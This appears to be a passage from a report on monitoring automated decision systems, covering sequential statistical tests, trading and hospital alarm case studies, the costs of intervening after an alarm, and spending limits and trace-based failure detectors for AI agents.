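The false alarm guarantee holds for any fair bet, but the speed of detection depends on which bet the lender chooses. If the true default rate is 8%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 180 loans. If it is 5%, the same bet loses money in the long run, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The lender can divide the initial dollar equally among bets designed for default rates of 5%, 6% and 8%. It then needs about 250 loans to detect a rate of 8% and about 3,400 to detect 5%.

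### Allowing for an imprecise model

No model is exactly right, so with enough data a good test of an exact prediction will reject almost any model. Drift measures have the same problem in large samples. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, instead test a model that gives a range of probabilities. A bet must then be fair for every probability in the range, so the gambler can expect to win only if the true probability lies outside it.

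For the lender, this might mean accepting any default rate from 3% to 5%. A bet designed for 8% would then pay 1.6 times the stake for each default instead of double, and the lender would need about 370 loans to detect a rate of 8%, compared with about 180 for the exact model. In return, a default rate of 4.2% would rarely set off an alarm.

Kurečka and colleagues also show that a monitor's detection speed depends heavily on which cases it groups together. In one simulation, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. Under the model, each move should succeed 65% to 85% of the time. An unmodelled wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. A monitor that learned about each cell separately took about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm, although the wind was the same everywhere. One that used the agent's position to combine evidence across cells took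 about 350. An ideal monitor with information about the wind took 130.

Combining errors that run in opposite directions can hide a fault completely. Another monitor used only the probability the model had assigned to each result. When the agent moved left and right equally often, the two errors cancelled out and this monitor could not detect the wind. Similarly, a lender that tracks only its total default rate will miss a fault that makes its model underestimate the risk of tenants and overestimate the risk of homeowners by the same amount.

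Of the 925 simulated cases, 148 had an environment that matched the model, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5% in each of them. The researchers' main monitor missed 5.0% of the faulty runs that the ideal monitor caught, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In these simulations, the result of each step was visible immediately.

### Which mortgages prepay, not how many

Xu applied anytime-valid tests to prepayment on real mortgages. Borrowers prepay when they pay off a mortgage early, usually to refinance at a lower rate, and the lender loses the interest it had expected. When market rates fall, many more borrowers prepay than a model predicts. The bank then needs to know whether the predictions are merely too low overall or no longer identify which borrowers are likely to prepay. It can adjust the overall level of the predictions if they are merely too low, but otherwise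 it has to review the model.

Xu's method takes the month's number of prepayments as given and tests only which loans prepaid. Suppose the model gives loan A four times the odds of loan B, and exactly one of the two prepays. The probability that it was A is 80% if the model's odds are right and 50% if its scores contain no information. A general rise in prepayments multiplies the odds of both loans equally, so it doesn't affect these figures. The slope measures how strongly the scores are related to which loans prepay. It is 1 if the model's odds are right and 0 if the scores contain no information. At a slope of 0.5, the real odds of A would be only twice those of B.

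The data cover 1.3 million US mortgages from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, issued between 1999 and 2024. Xu built the models and ran them on the historical data month by month; no bank was using them. The main model combines decision trees and is retrained each January on the previous ten years of data. Other versions were not retrained after a given year, and one model was a simpler logistic formula. Each month, the monitor examined 20,000 loans. It ran three tests in parallel: one for the number of prepayments, one for a slope below 0.646, and one for any change in the slope. Xu set the 0.646 limit by subtracting 0.10 from a cautious estimate of the main model's slope in 2001–2003.

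| Model | Monitoring began | Number alarm | Low-slope alarm | Changed-slope alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained yearly | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | January 2005 (up) |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | March 2005 (down) |
| Logistic formula | January 2004 | January 2004 | May 2007 | March 2006 (down) |
| Frozen in 2006 | January 2007 | October 2007 | None | None |
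| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | January 2010 | None | August 2011 (down) |
| Frozen in 2012 | January 2013 | November 2013 | None | None |
| Retrained yearly | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | August 2019 (up) |
| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | April 2018 (down) |

Monitoring ended in December 2015 for the first six runs and in August 2025 for the last two. All the models eventually mispredicted the number of prepayments, and in the final period even the retrained one was beyond the alarm limit in 69 of 116 months. Changes in the slope were rarer, and every downward alarm was for a frozen model or the logistic formula. The upward alarm in January 2005 coincided with the first retraining after monitoring began, so it may reflect a change in the scale of the model's scores more than a change in borrowers.

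To measure false alarms, Xu kept the real loans and monthly totals but drew at random which loans prepaid, using a constant slope. The changed-slope test raised an alarm in 6% to 7% of simulations for the three models monitored from 2004 to 2015, and in 4.1% and 1.6% for the two later monitoring runs. These results are much better than the test's formal guarantee, which is only an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm.

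Common monitoring charts did much worse. Banks often track the AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a loan that prepaid above one that did not. About 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUC up to 2015 would have occurred even with a constant slope, though the range is wide (57% to 100%). In separate simulations with a constant slope, an AUC chart with the usual industry limits raised an alarm in at least 99.75% of runs, and the population stability index raised one in every run.

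The evidence for the new method has several weaknesses. Xu registered a different low-slope test before downloading the loan data, then chose the one in the table as the main test after seeing the results. At its original limit, the registered test raised false alarms in about half of the 12-year runs at the boundary slope. Xu predicted that this test would raise an alarm on the model frozen in 2015, but it did not. That model's slope averaged 0.76 over the period, well above a limit based on data from 2001–2003, so the limit was probably too lenient.

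The registered test was also slow. With its limit recalibrated, it took a median of 45 months to detect a simulated fall in the slope from 1 to 0.55, while a CUSUM of the scores took 16. But the CUSUM also raised alarms in about 80% of runs in which only the number of prepayments changed, so a bank would have to investigate each alarm to find its cause. Small lenders would wait longest, since Xu's method took a median of 4 months to detect a modest fall in the slope to 0.90 with 20,000 loans, but 26 months with 2,000.

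The tests also assume that, after allowing for the month's overall level, one borrower's decision doesn't affect another's, and that a single slope fits all scores. For the model frozen in 2003, the second assumption failed a statistical check in 47 of 144 months, when about seven failures would be expected by chance. Prepayments avoid two of a lender's main difficulties, since they show up in the month they happen and every loan in the data has already been made. A monitor for defaults would have to wait for outcomes, and neither kind of monitor provides any information about rejected applicants.

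### Zillow's unsold homes

No test can use outcomes that don't exist yet. Zillow, a US property website, bought homes, renovated them and resold them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). The company had an expected range for its results. On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes.

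Zillow's margin in the second quarter of 2021 was 5.76%, far above that range, after home prices rose at an unprecedented rate. The result was profitable, but it showed that prices could move much further than the range allowed. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). By November, it expected a margin between −5% and −7% for the fourth quarter. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's admission that its forecasts had missed "in both directions" by much more than it had thought possible.

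On 2 November, Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for, and announced that it would close its home-buying business (Zillow, 2021). According to Zillow's annual report, *Form 10-K*, these reductions totaled $407.9 million for the year, and the division that included home buying lost $881 million before tax.

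The $304 million was an early-warning measure because it was based on new estimates of selling prices as well as completed sales. Such estimates can be wrong. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but later reported that losses on its homes had been smaller than expected.

The filings don't separate errors in the pricing model from decisions by managers. Zillow also blamed the pandemic, shortages of labour and supplies, and its limited capacity to renovate homes. So the case is better evidence about delay than about the model's quality.

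A company in this position can limit how many homes it buys before the first results arrive. At Zillow's third-quarter pace, it would buy about 19,000 homes during a six-month delay. If it overpaid by $20,000 for each, it would lose about $390 million before it knew all the resale prices for the first month's homes. With a limit of 1,000 purchases a month, the same error would cost $120 million.

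## What should happen after an alarm

When faults are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor is good. Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them faulty, and the monitor flags 80% of faulty decisions and 1% of sound ones. It catches 8 faults and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. An officer who opens ten flagged files has an almost 50% chance of finding no faults.

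The width of the expected range changes these numbers. Here the wide range flags 50% of faulty decisions and 0.1% of sound ones, and the narrow range flags 90% and 5%:

| Expected range | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Medium | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Narrow | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A lender that acts only when many separate checks fail at once can still get false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why. A system might compare each person with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time, and flag anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But any 15 matches trigger a flag, and an innocent person matches five indicators on average, so the system would flag about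 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. With 2,000 indicators and the same threshold, it would flag about 83,000. A lender that adds checks therefore also has to raise the number of failures it requires.

### Choosing the range by cost

The lender can choose between the three ranges once it knows the average harm from a missed fault, H, and the cost of reviewing an alarm, R:

Expected cost = missed faults × H + alarms × R

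If H is $2,000 and R is $20, the wide range costs $10,300, the medium range $6,160 and the narrow range $12,180. With no monitor, the ten faults would cost $20,000. The medium range is cheapest as long as a missed fault costs between about $620 and $8,000. The wide range is better if a missed fault costs less than about $620, and the narrow range is better if it costs more than about $8,000.

For a single decision, the lender should raise an alarm if qH is greater than R, where q is the probability of a fault. Here that means q must be above 1%. When considering a narrower range, the lender should apply this test to the extra alarms it adds, not to the average alarm. Moving from the medium range to the narrow one adds 401 alarms, and only one of them (0.25%) identifies a real fault, so the change isn't worth making.

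This rule assumes that a review always repairs a fault and never harms a sound decision. If the response repairs only a share v of faults, and does harm D to each sound decision it interrupts, an alarm is worth raising when

q × v × H > R + (1 − q) × D

The right range depends on what the lender does after an alarm. If officers correct only half of the faulty quotes they open, the limit for q rises from 1% to 2%. If holding a sound quote also drives away one applicant in 50, at a loss of $1,000 each, D is $20 and the limit rises to about 4%.

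### Five responses

| Response | Delay | If the decision was faulty | If the decision was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | None | It takes effect, and the lender can only correct it later | Almost no harm |
| Warn someone | Seconds | It takes effect unless that person acts | A distraction, which may make people ignore later warnings |
| Hold it for a person | Minutes to days | Nothing happens until the person decides | The customer waits, and the person may make the decision worse |
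| Block it | Until someone submits it again | Nothing happens | The customer loses a loan or a trade |
| Fall back to a simpler system | Usually little | The result depends on whether the simpler system is right | The customer may get a worse decision |

The lender also has to consider whether it can undo the decision. It can correct a badly priced quote the next day, so a log may be enough if someone reads it in time. It may never recover a payment to a stranger's account, so it should hold unusual payments. Interventions can be irreversible too. If a monitor blocks a sound order to sell shares while the market is falling, the owner may never get that price again. Switching automatically to a simpler model needs the most care, because a simpler model is not always a safe substitute, as the earlier comparison showed.

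A hospital in Shanghai used prescription-checking software with three levels of response. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1% of the prescriptions that triggered them. Warnings, which required the doctor to change the prescription or give a reason, stopped 54%. Mandatory alerts, which required a change, stopped 97%.

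The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hospital used different levels for different rules. Doctors' responses also depended on the kind of problem. The system stopped 68% of the prescriptions it flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those it flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Tang and colleagues counted stopped prescriptions and did not count how many patients were better off.

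The hospital's system could also hold a prescription for a pharmacist to review if the doctor gave a reason for keeping it. But if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the system let the prescription through. Pharmacists missed this deadline in 295 of 1,384 cases. A hold that expires so quickly is little more than a warning, so a lender needs to decide in advance what happens to a held quote when nobody is available.

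### Price and size limits in automated trading

Automated trading has the fullest public record of range checks that act in real time. A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anybody notices, so brokers need automatic checks. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a market access rule that required such checks for brokers with direct access to an exchange.

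The rule requires two kinds of financial limit, according to an SEC staff guide. Brokers must reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must also stop orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. For example, a broker might reject any order above $10 million and stop a customer's orders once they total $200 million. If a program sends 500 orders of $1 million each, every order is within the size limit, but the total limit blocks all orders after the first 200.

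The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the checks to act before an order reaches the market and, with limited exceptions, to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control.

The rule lets brokers set their own limits, and they often set them badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of inspection findings from the US brokerage industry's regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted some types of order from their price checks or had no procedure for reversing temporary increases in limits. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order that triggered a warning, and that a supervisor review those reasons. It also suggests having a backup price source in case the usual one fails.

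### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, orders meant for the new software activated the old program, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. The program kept sending these smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled, because Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the program. As a result, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

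Knight had several limits and warnings, but none of them stopped the orders:

- A price limit rejected orders more than 9.5% away from the best market price. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion.
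- A monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, and raised no automatic alarms. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.
- An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably not have helped. The SEC pointed to a simpler check that Knight lacked: comparing the orders that left the system with the orders that had entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the expected range for the total bought is 0 to 1,000, which can be set without statistics.

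Knight's response made the problem worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so the old program ran on those too. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have delayed customers' orders, but each minute of trading cost Knight an average of about $10 million, judging by the SEC's figures.

### Citigroup, 2022

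On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The main sources for what followed are the *Final Notices* (2024) from two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

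Citigroup had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which only produced a warning:

| Limit | Level | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one company | $2 billion | Hard | With the limit on shares, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in one company | 200 million | Hard | See above |
| Value of all the orders together | $100 million | Soft | The trader overrode it |
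| Value of the order for one company | $50 million | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of the company's average daily trading | 30% | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| Change in price since the order arrived | 15% | Suspends trading in that share | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |

The software put 711 warnings in one window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft limits with one click. A missing price feed made this mistake easier because the software used a price of −1 instead, so the value the trader checked was −58,000,000, which looked right. The missing feed also meant that the warning about the total value did not include the total. A final window showed the total, about $196 billion after the hard limits had removed some orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

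Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another seven orders and began to sell the rest in small pieces. Its automatic controls suspended 242 orders in progress, worth $163 billion. But the usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacement did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders after about 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

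The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The $2 billion limit per company was a poor substitute, because the mistaken orders averaged $1.3 billion per company. Citigroup had also loosened the limit on price changes from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had restored the 5% limit and added the $4 billion limit in London.

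The new limit on total value will catch only very large errors. If the trader had entered ten times the intended amount, the orders would have totalled $580 million, far below the $4 billion limit. Citigroup still needs people to take warnings about smaller mistakes seriously.

### How people treat frequent alarms

Hospitals have the best data on how people respond to alarms. A smart infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, compares the dose a nurse enters with limits stored in a drug library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps raised about one alert for every three infusions. Staff overrode 92.9% of alerts from soft limits and 97.8% of alerts about large changes in the infusion rate.

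Hard limits caused only 2.5 alerts per 100 infusions but accounted for 68% of what Souza and colleagues called "good catches", cases in which staff reprogrammed the pump. The 68% figure probably overstates the benefit of hard limits because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, even though staff could also respond by running the pump without the drug library. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

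Other medical alerts have similar override rates. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts that one electronic record system showed them in 2023.

These numbers don't prove that people ignore good alarms. In the lender's example, a perfectly careful officer would dismiss 93% of the alarms. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians can override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they know of a good reason for an exception. Souza and colleagues had no information on whether the overrides were appropriate.

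More selective alerts can have much higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a drug before, but only 40% for patients with one. They may have reasoned that patients who had tolerated the drug before could take it again, in which case the lower rate reflects clinical judgement rather than alert fatigue.

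Overrides are useful evidence about a model, but a lender can't tell from the override rate alone whether its officers are still paying attention. It can test this by adding a few applications with known errors to the queue and counting how many the officers correct.

### When the response does more harm than the fault

Even a prompt response to an accurate alarm may not help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with two AI models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A simulation can show what would have happened under other responses, whereas an ordinary record shows only what happened after the one somebody chose.

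The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its AI every 8 or 10 steps. They later restarted the simulation several times from each of these points, for a total of 128,340 restarts. Each time, they either let the robot continue or ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is gripping and pulls back before the AI takes over again. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

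Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot can do next. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 66 of 481 attempts on a demanding set of tasks. Of these failures, 14 contained a recoverable point if the robot could only continue, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery routine. But in one test with a deliberately weakened version of the model, fewer failures had a recoverable point when the robot used the routine (41 of 87) than when it continued (51 of 87).

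A third response was to stop the attempt and start again. The researchers assumed that each restart costs as much as ten typical successful attempts, because somebody has to reset the scene. They then calculated how many false alarms a monitor could afford. For a simple monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress, the calculation for 1,000 attempts is roughly as follows:

- 137 attempts fail, and the monitor flags 121 of them. It does so late, so stopping saves only 87 of the 220 steps, worth 0.09 of a restart. The total saving is about 10.8 restarts.
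- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 restarts, because the robot has to repeat an attempt that would have succeeded.
- The monitor can therefore afford about 9 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 1.0%.

The detector's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, so using it was worse than ignoring it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if its false alarm rate were no more than about 3%.

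Triggering the recovery routine instead of a restart reduced the damage from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. But on the two main sets of attempts, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

The researchers also used the costs to set the alarm threshold. For each of eight combinations of monitor and response, they chose the threshold with the lowest cost on one set of attempts and then applied it to another set. In five of the eight, this threshold raised no alarms on the new attempts, and the other three did not clearly beat doing nothing. For most of the monitors, the new attempts involved the same basic tasks, so results on unfamiliar tasks could differ.

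The monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons under standard detection measures, but in none of 15 under the cost measure. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. Such a score is useless for deciding when to step in, because it can't identify a failure with certainty until the attempt is over.

These results come from a simulation in which nothing breaks and a failure only wastes time. If a real robot were about to drop a glass or hit a person, stopping it would save far more than 87 steps. The failure rate also matters. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested another monitor on weakened models that failed more often, using the monitor was better than never intervening in three of the six evaluations.

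### How far this applies beyond robots

Language-model agents have shown the same problem. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when an agent would fail. It ranked an example from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On one set of questions, an agent's success rate fell from 64% without these interventions to at most 38.5% with them.

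Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple rule. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The intervention helps only if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, which is the same as

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the intervention turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures, so it could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. The interventions were crude, so these figures are weak evidence of what a competent human reviewer would achieve.

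A better response, used more selectively, can improve results. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also replayed agents' tasks from saved points. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, the best action was to call in an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%, so the risk score alone was not enough to choose between them. They then trained a controller on the results of the interventions. On 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the helper, this controller asked for help on 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller that used the risk score asked for help on 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

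The cause of a failure also affects which response will work. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined monitors for agents that repair software. A second try often works if the agent was unlucky, but not if the problem is too hard for it. The monitors mostly detected hard problems and weak models rather than unlucky runs, so their alarms were little help in deciding when to try again. For a hard problem, stopping or asking a person would make more sense.

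Hardly any false alarms are acceptable for robots, but more are acceptable where a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed fault. In the lender's example, the medium range catches 8 faults, each of which saves $2,000 less the $20 review. The total saving of $15,840 would pay for 792 false alarms, or almost 8% of sound decisions. That is about eight times the acceptable rate for the robot's monitor, even though the robot failed more than 100 times as often. Blocking Citigroup's $444 billion of orders would have been even more worthwhile, since a false alarm would have taken only a few minutes of a trader's time.

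Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before turning on an intervention. For the lender, 50 ordinary loans would almost certainly include no faulty ones. The lender could instead have another officer reprice 200 flagged quotes, about 15 of which should be faulty. It could then count how many faults the original reviewer corrected and how many sound quotes the reviewer made worse.

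## Which ranges can be set for an agent

A monitor can compare a loan's interest rate with a single range, because the rate is one number and the AI produces it once. An agent that handles a complaint for an online shop might read the customer's message, look up the order, open the returns policy, issue a refund and write a reply. Each step is an output, and most are tool calls, requests to other software such as the order database. Two acceptable runs of the same task can also differ in the number and order of their steps. No single number describes a whole run, so the monitor has to combine several measurements of the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps.

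### What a monitor can measure

For the shop's refund agent, the ranges for one run might look like this:

| Quantity | Usual range | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $0 to $250 | A refund of $1,299 for a $12.99 item | $40 sent to the wrong card |
| Customer records opened | 1 to 3 | The agent opens 400 records | It opens one record, for the wrong customer |
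| Number and kind of tool calls | 3 to 15 calls to four permitted tools | 80 searches for the same order | One unnecessary refund |
| Order of steps | Policy check before refund | A refund before the agent looks up the order | The agent opens the policy and misreads it |
| Duration | 20 seconds to 4 minutes | A loop that lasts all night | A quick wrong answer |
| Final state of the accounts | Total refunds no larger than the payment | Two full refunds for one order | A full refund when the customer was owed half |

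The monitor can check the first five while the agent is working and stop the run if necessary. It can check the complete final state only at the end, but it can check each change to an account before the software makes it.

### Limits for a refund agent

Suppose the agent issues 130 refunds a day, averaging $50, for a total of about $6,500. Over the past three months, 99% of sound refunds were below $250, and the daily total never exceeded $9,000. The shop sets three limits: $250 for one refund, $400 for one customer in 30 days, and $10,000 for all refunds in a day. A person has to approve any refund that would exceed one of these limits.

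The limit per refund catches the misplaced decimal point that turns $12.99 into $1,299. It also delays one or two valid refunds a day, which a person can easily review.

The limit per customer catches repeated refunds. Suppose the payment service is slow to confirm a $90 refund, so the agent keeps retrying, and every attempt goes through. Each refund is well below $250, but the fifth would bring the total to $450, so the software holds it. By then the customer has received $360, which is $270 too much.

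The daily limit catches a fault that affects many customers. If the agent misreads a new policy and pays out $3 in wrong refunds for every $1 in correct ones, the software stops it after about $7,500 of wrong refunds. A smaller fault that adds $2,000 a day would bring the usual total to only $8,500, which is under the daily limit and would raise no alarm. It would cost the shop about $60,000 a month unless the shop also kept a running total of small excesses, as in the CUSUM test.

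These limits work only if the refund software enforces them, because an agent could ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. All copies of the agent also have to share the same counters. If ten copies each have their own daily limit of $10,000, together they can pay out $100,000 a day.

None of the three limits would stop a $40 refund to the wrong card. To stop that, the shop needs exact rules about the accounts, such as requiring that money go back to the original payment method. Exact rules can also stop bad refunds sooner than ranges based on past behaviour. A rule that refunds can't exceed the price of the order would have stopped the second $90 refund, while the customer limit let four through.

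An agent may break a rule along the way even when the accounts are right at the end. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines five such rules for agents in a simulated shop, covering order status, matching lists of replacement items, stock quantities, product variants and where refunds go. Of 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, including six that broke the refund rule. Of 94 failed runs, 19 broke at least one rule. The shop's software rejected a forbidden action in most of the 21 successful runs but rejected nothing in five, so its checks did not fully enforce the written policy.

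One task shows why the order of steps matters. If the shop couldn't both exchange and return a pair of boots, the customer preferred an exchange. One agent started with a return, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another completed the exchange first and succeeded. Both agents used permitted tools, and a check that only counted calls would have been unlikely to distinguish the runs.

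### Learning the usual order of steps

The shop could write rules about the order of steps by hand, but it would have to think of every sensible sequence. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead learns the usual sequences from past traces. The method produces a finite-state machine, which can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows. Each box, or state, stands for the kind of step the agent has just taken, and each arrow for a kind of step that has followed it.

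The method first turns every message and tool call into a symbol, such as "look up order". It then merges all the points in the traces that come right after the same symbol into one state. The state machine for an agent with 18 symbols therefore has 19 states, one for each symbol and one for the start. The method drops any transition that appears only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

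The frequency of each arrow gives the probability of the next step. If the agent has looked up an order 1,000 times and checked the policy next 800 times, the probability is about 80%. The method adds one to every count, so a step that never occurred in the data gets a small probability instead of zero. The surprise of a step with probability p is −log₂(p), measured in bits, and a run's score is the average over its steps:

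| Usual run | Probability | Surprise | Odd run | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, then look up order | 90% | 0.15 | Message, then look up order | 90% | 0.15 |
| Look up order, then check policy | 80% | 0.32 | Look up order, then refund | 2% | 5.64 |
| Check policy, then refund | 50% | 1.00 | Refund, then refund again | 1% | 6.64 |
| Refund, then reply | 95% | 0.07 | Refund, then reply | 95% | 0.07 |
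| Average | | 0.39 | Average | | 3.13 |

If almost all past runs scored below 2 bits, the shop could set 2 bits as the top of its expected range, and the second run would trigger an alarm.

The symbols leave out most of the content, so refunds of $40 and $40,000 look the same. The machine also stores only the last step. If the agent issues a refund just after a customer message, the machine has no record of whether the agent checked the policy earlier. In Cho and colleagues' tests, adding one more step of memory slightly reduced the average accuracy of failure prediction.

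### How well the sequences predict failure

Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets with almost 32,000 traces. The machines had between 7 and 43 states. Three datasets were unsuitable for predicting failure because one contained only failures, one did not record success or failure, and one revealed the outcome in the last step. For the other nine, the table gives the AUC for separating failed runs from successful ones, measured on runs held back from training. Random guessing would give 0.50.

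| Dataset | Task | Traces | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Telephone and data support | 1,824 | 0.94 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 8,337 | 0.90 |
| ATBench | Mixed tasks, labelled safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| AgentNet | Using desktop programs | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| tau2-bench airline | Airline customer service | 800 | 0.86 |
| SWE-agent | Repairing software | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| tau2-bench retail | Retail customer service | 1,824 | 0.78 |
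| OSWorld | Using an operating system | 2,166 | 0.77 |
| SWE-smith | Repairing software (synthetic data) | 500 | 0.70 |

These results came from a classifier that combined five measures of surprise with the number of visits to each state, message lengths, error rates and timing. The researchers trained it on runs with known outcomes, so an organization without labelled failures could not do the same.

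A simpler check, whether the machine has an arrow for every step of a run, was no better than guessing. Failed runs rarely contain steps that haven't been seen before. On the coding tasks, they mostly repeat familiar kinds of step. In the SWE-agent data, failed runs returned to earlier kinds of step 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful runs. On WebArena, failed runs had fewer returns than successful ones, about 6 compared with 10, perhaps because a good search of a website involves going back. A limit on loops that suits a coding agent could therefore stop a web agent's successful runs.

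Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that watches a run in progress. For SWE-agent, the monitor tracked the cycle rate, roughly the share of steps that return to a kind of step the agent has already taken. At a high threshold, all its alarms were correct, but it caught only 11.3% of failures. Lowering the threshold raised that share to 85.2%, with 86.4% of alarms correct.

The second result looks good until one knows that 84.3% of the runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would be right 84.3% of the time and catch every failure. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 400 test runs:

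| Rule | Failures caught, out of 337 | Successful runs flagged, out of 63 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 337 | 63 | 84.3% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 | 45 | 86.4% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 220 | 23 | 90.5% |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 | 6 | 95.6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 100% |

The lower threshold flags 45 of 63 successful runs, a false alarm rate of 71%, so most of its alarms would be false if failures were rare. The highest threshold is more useful, for example to restart an agent that is hopelessly stuck. But with only 63 successful runs in the test, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

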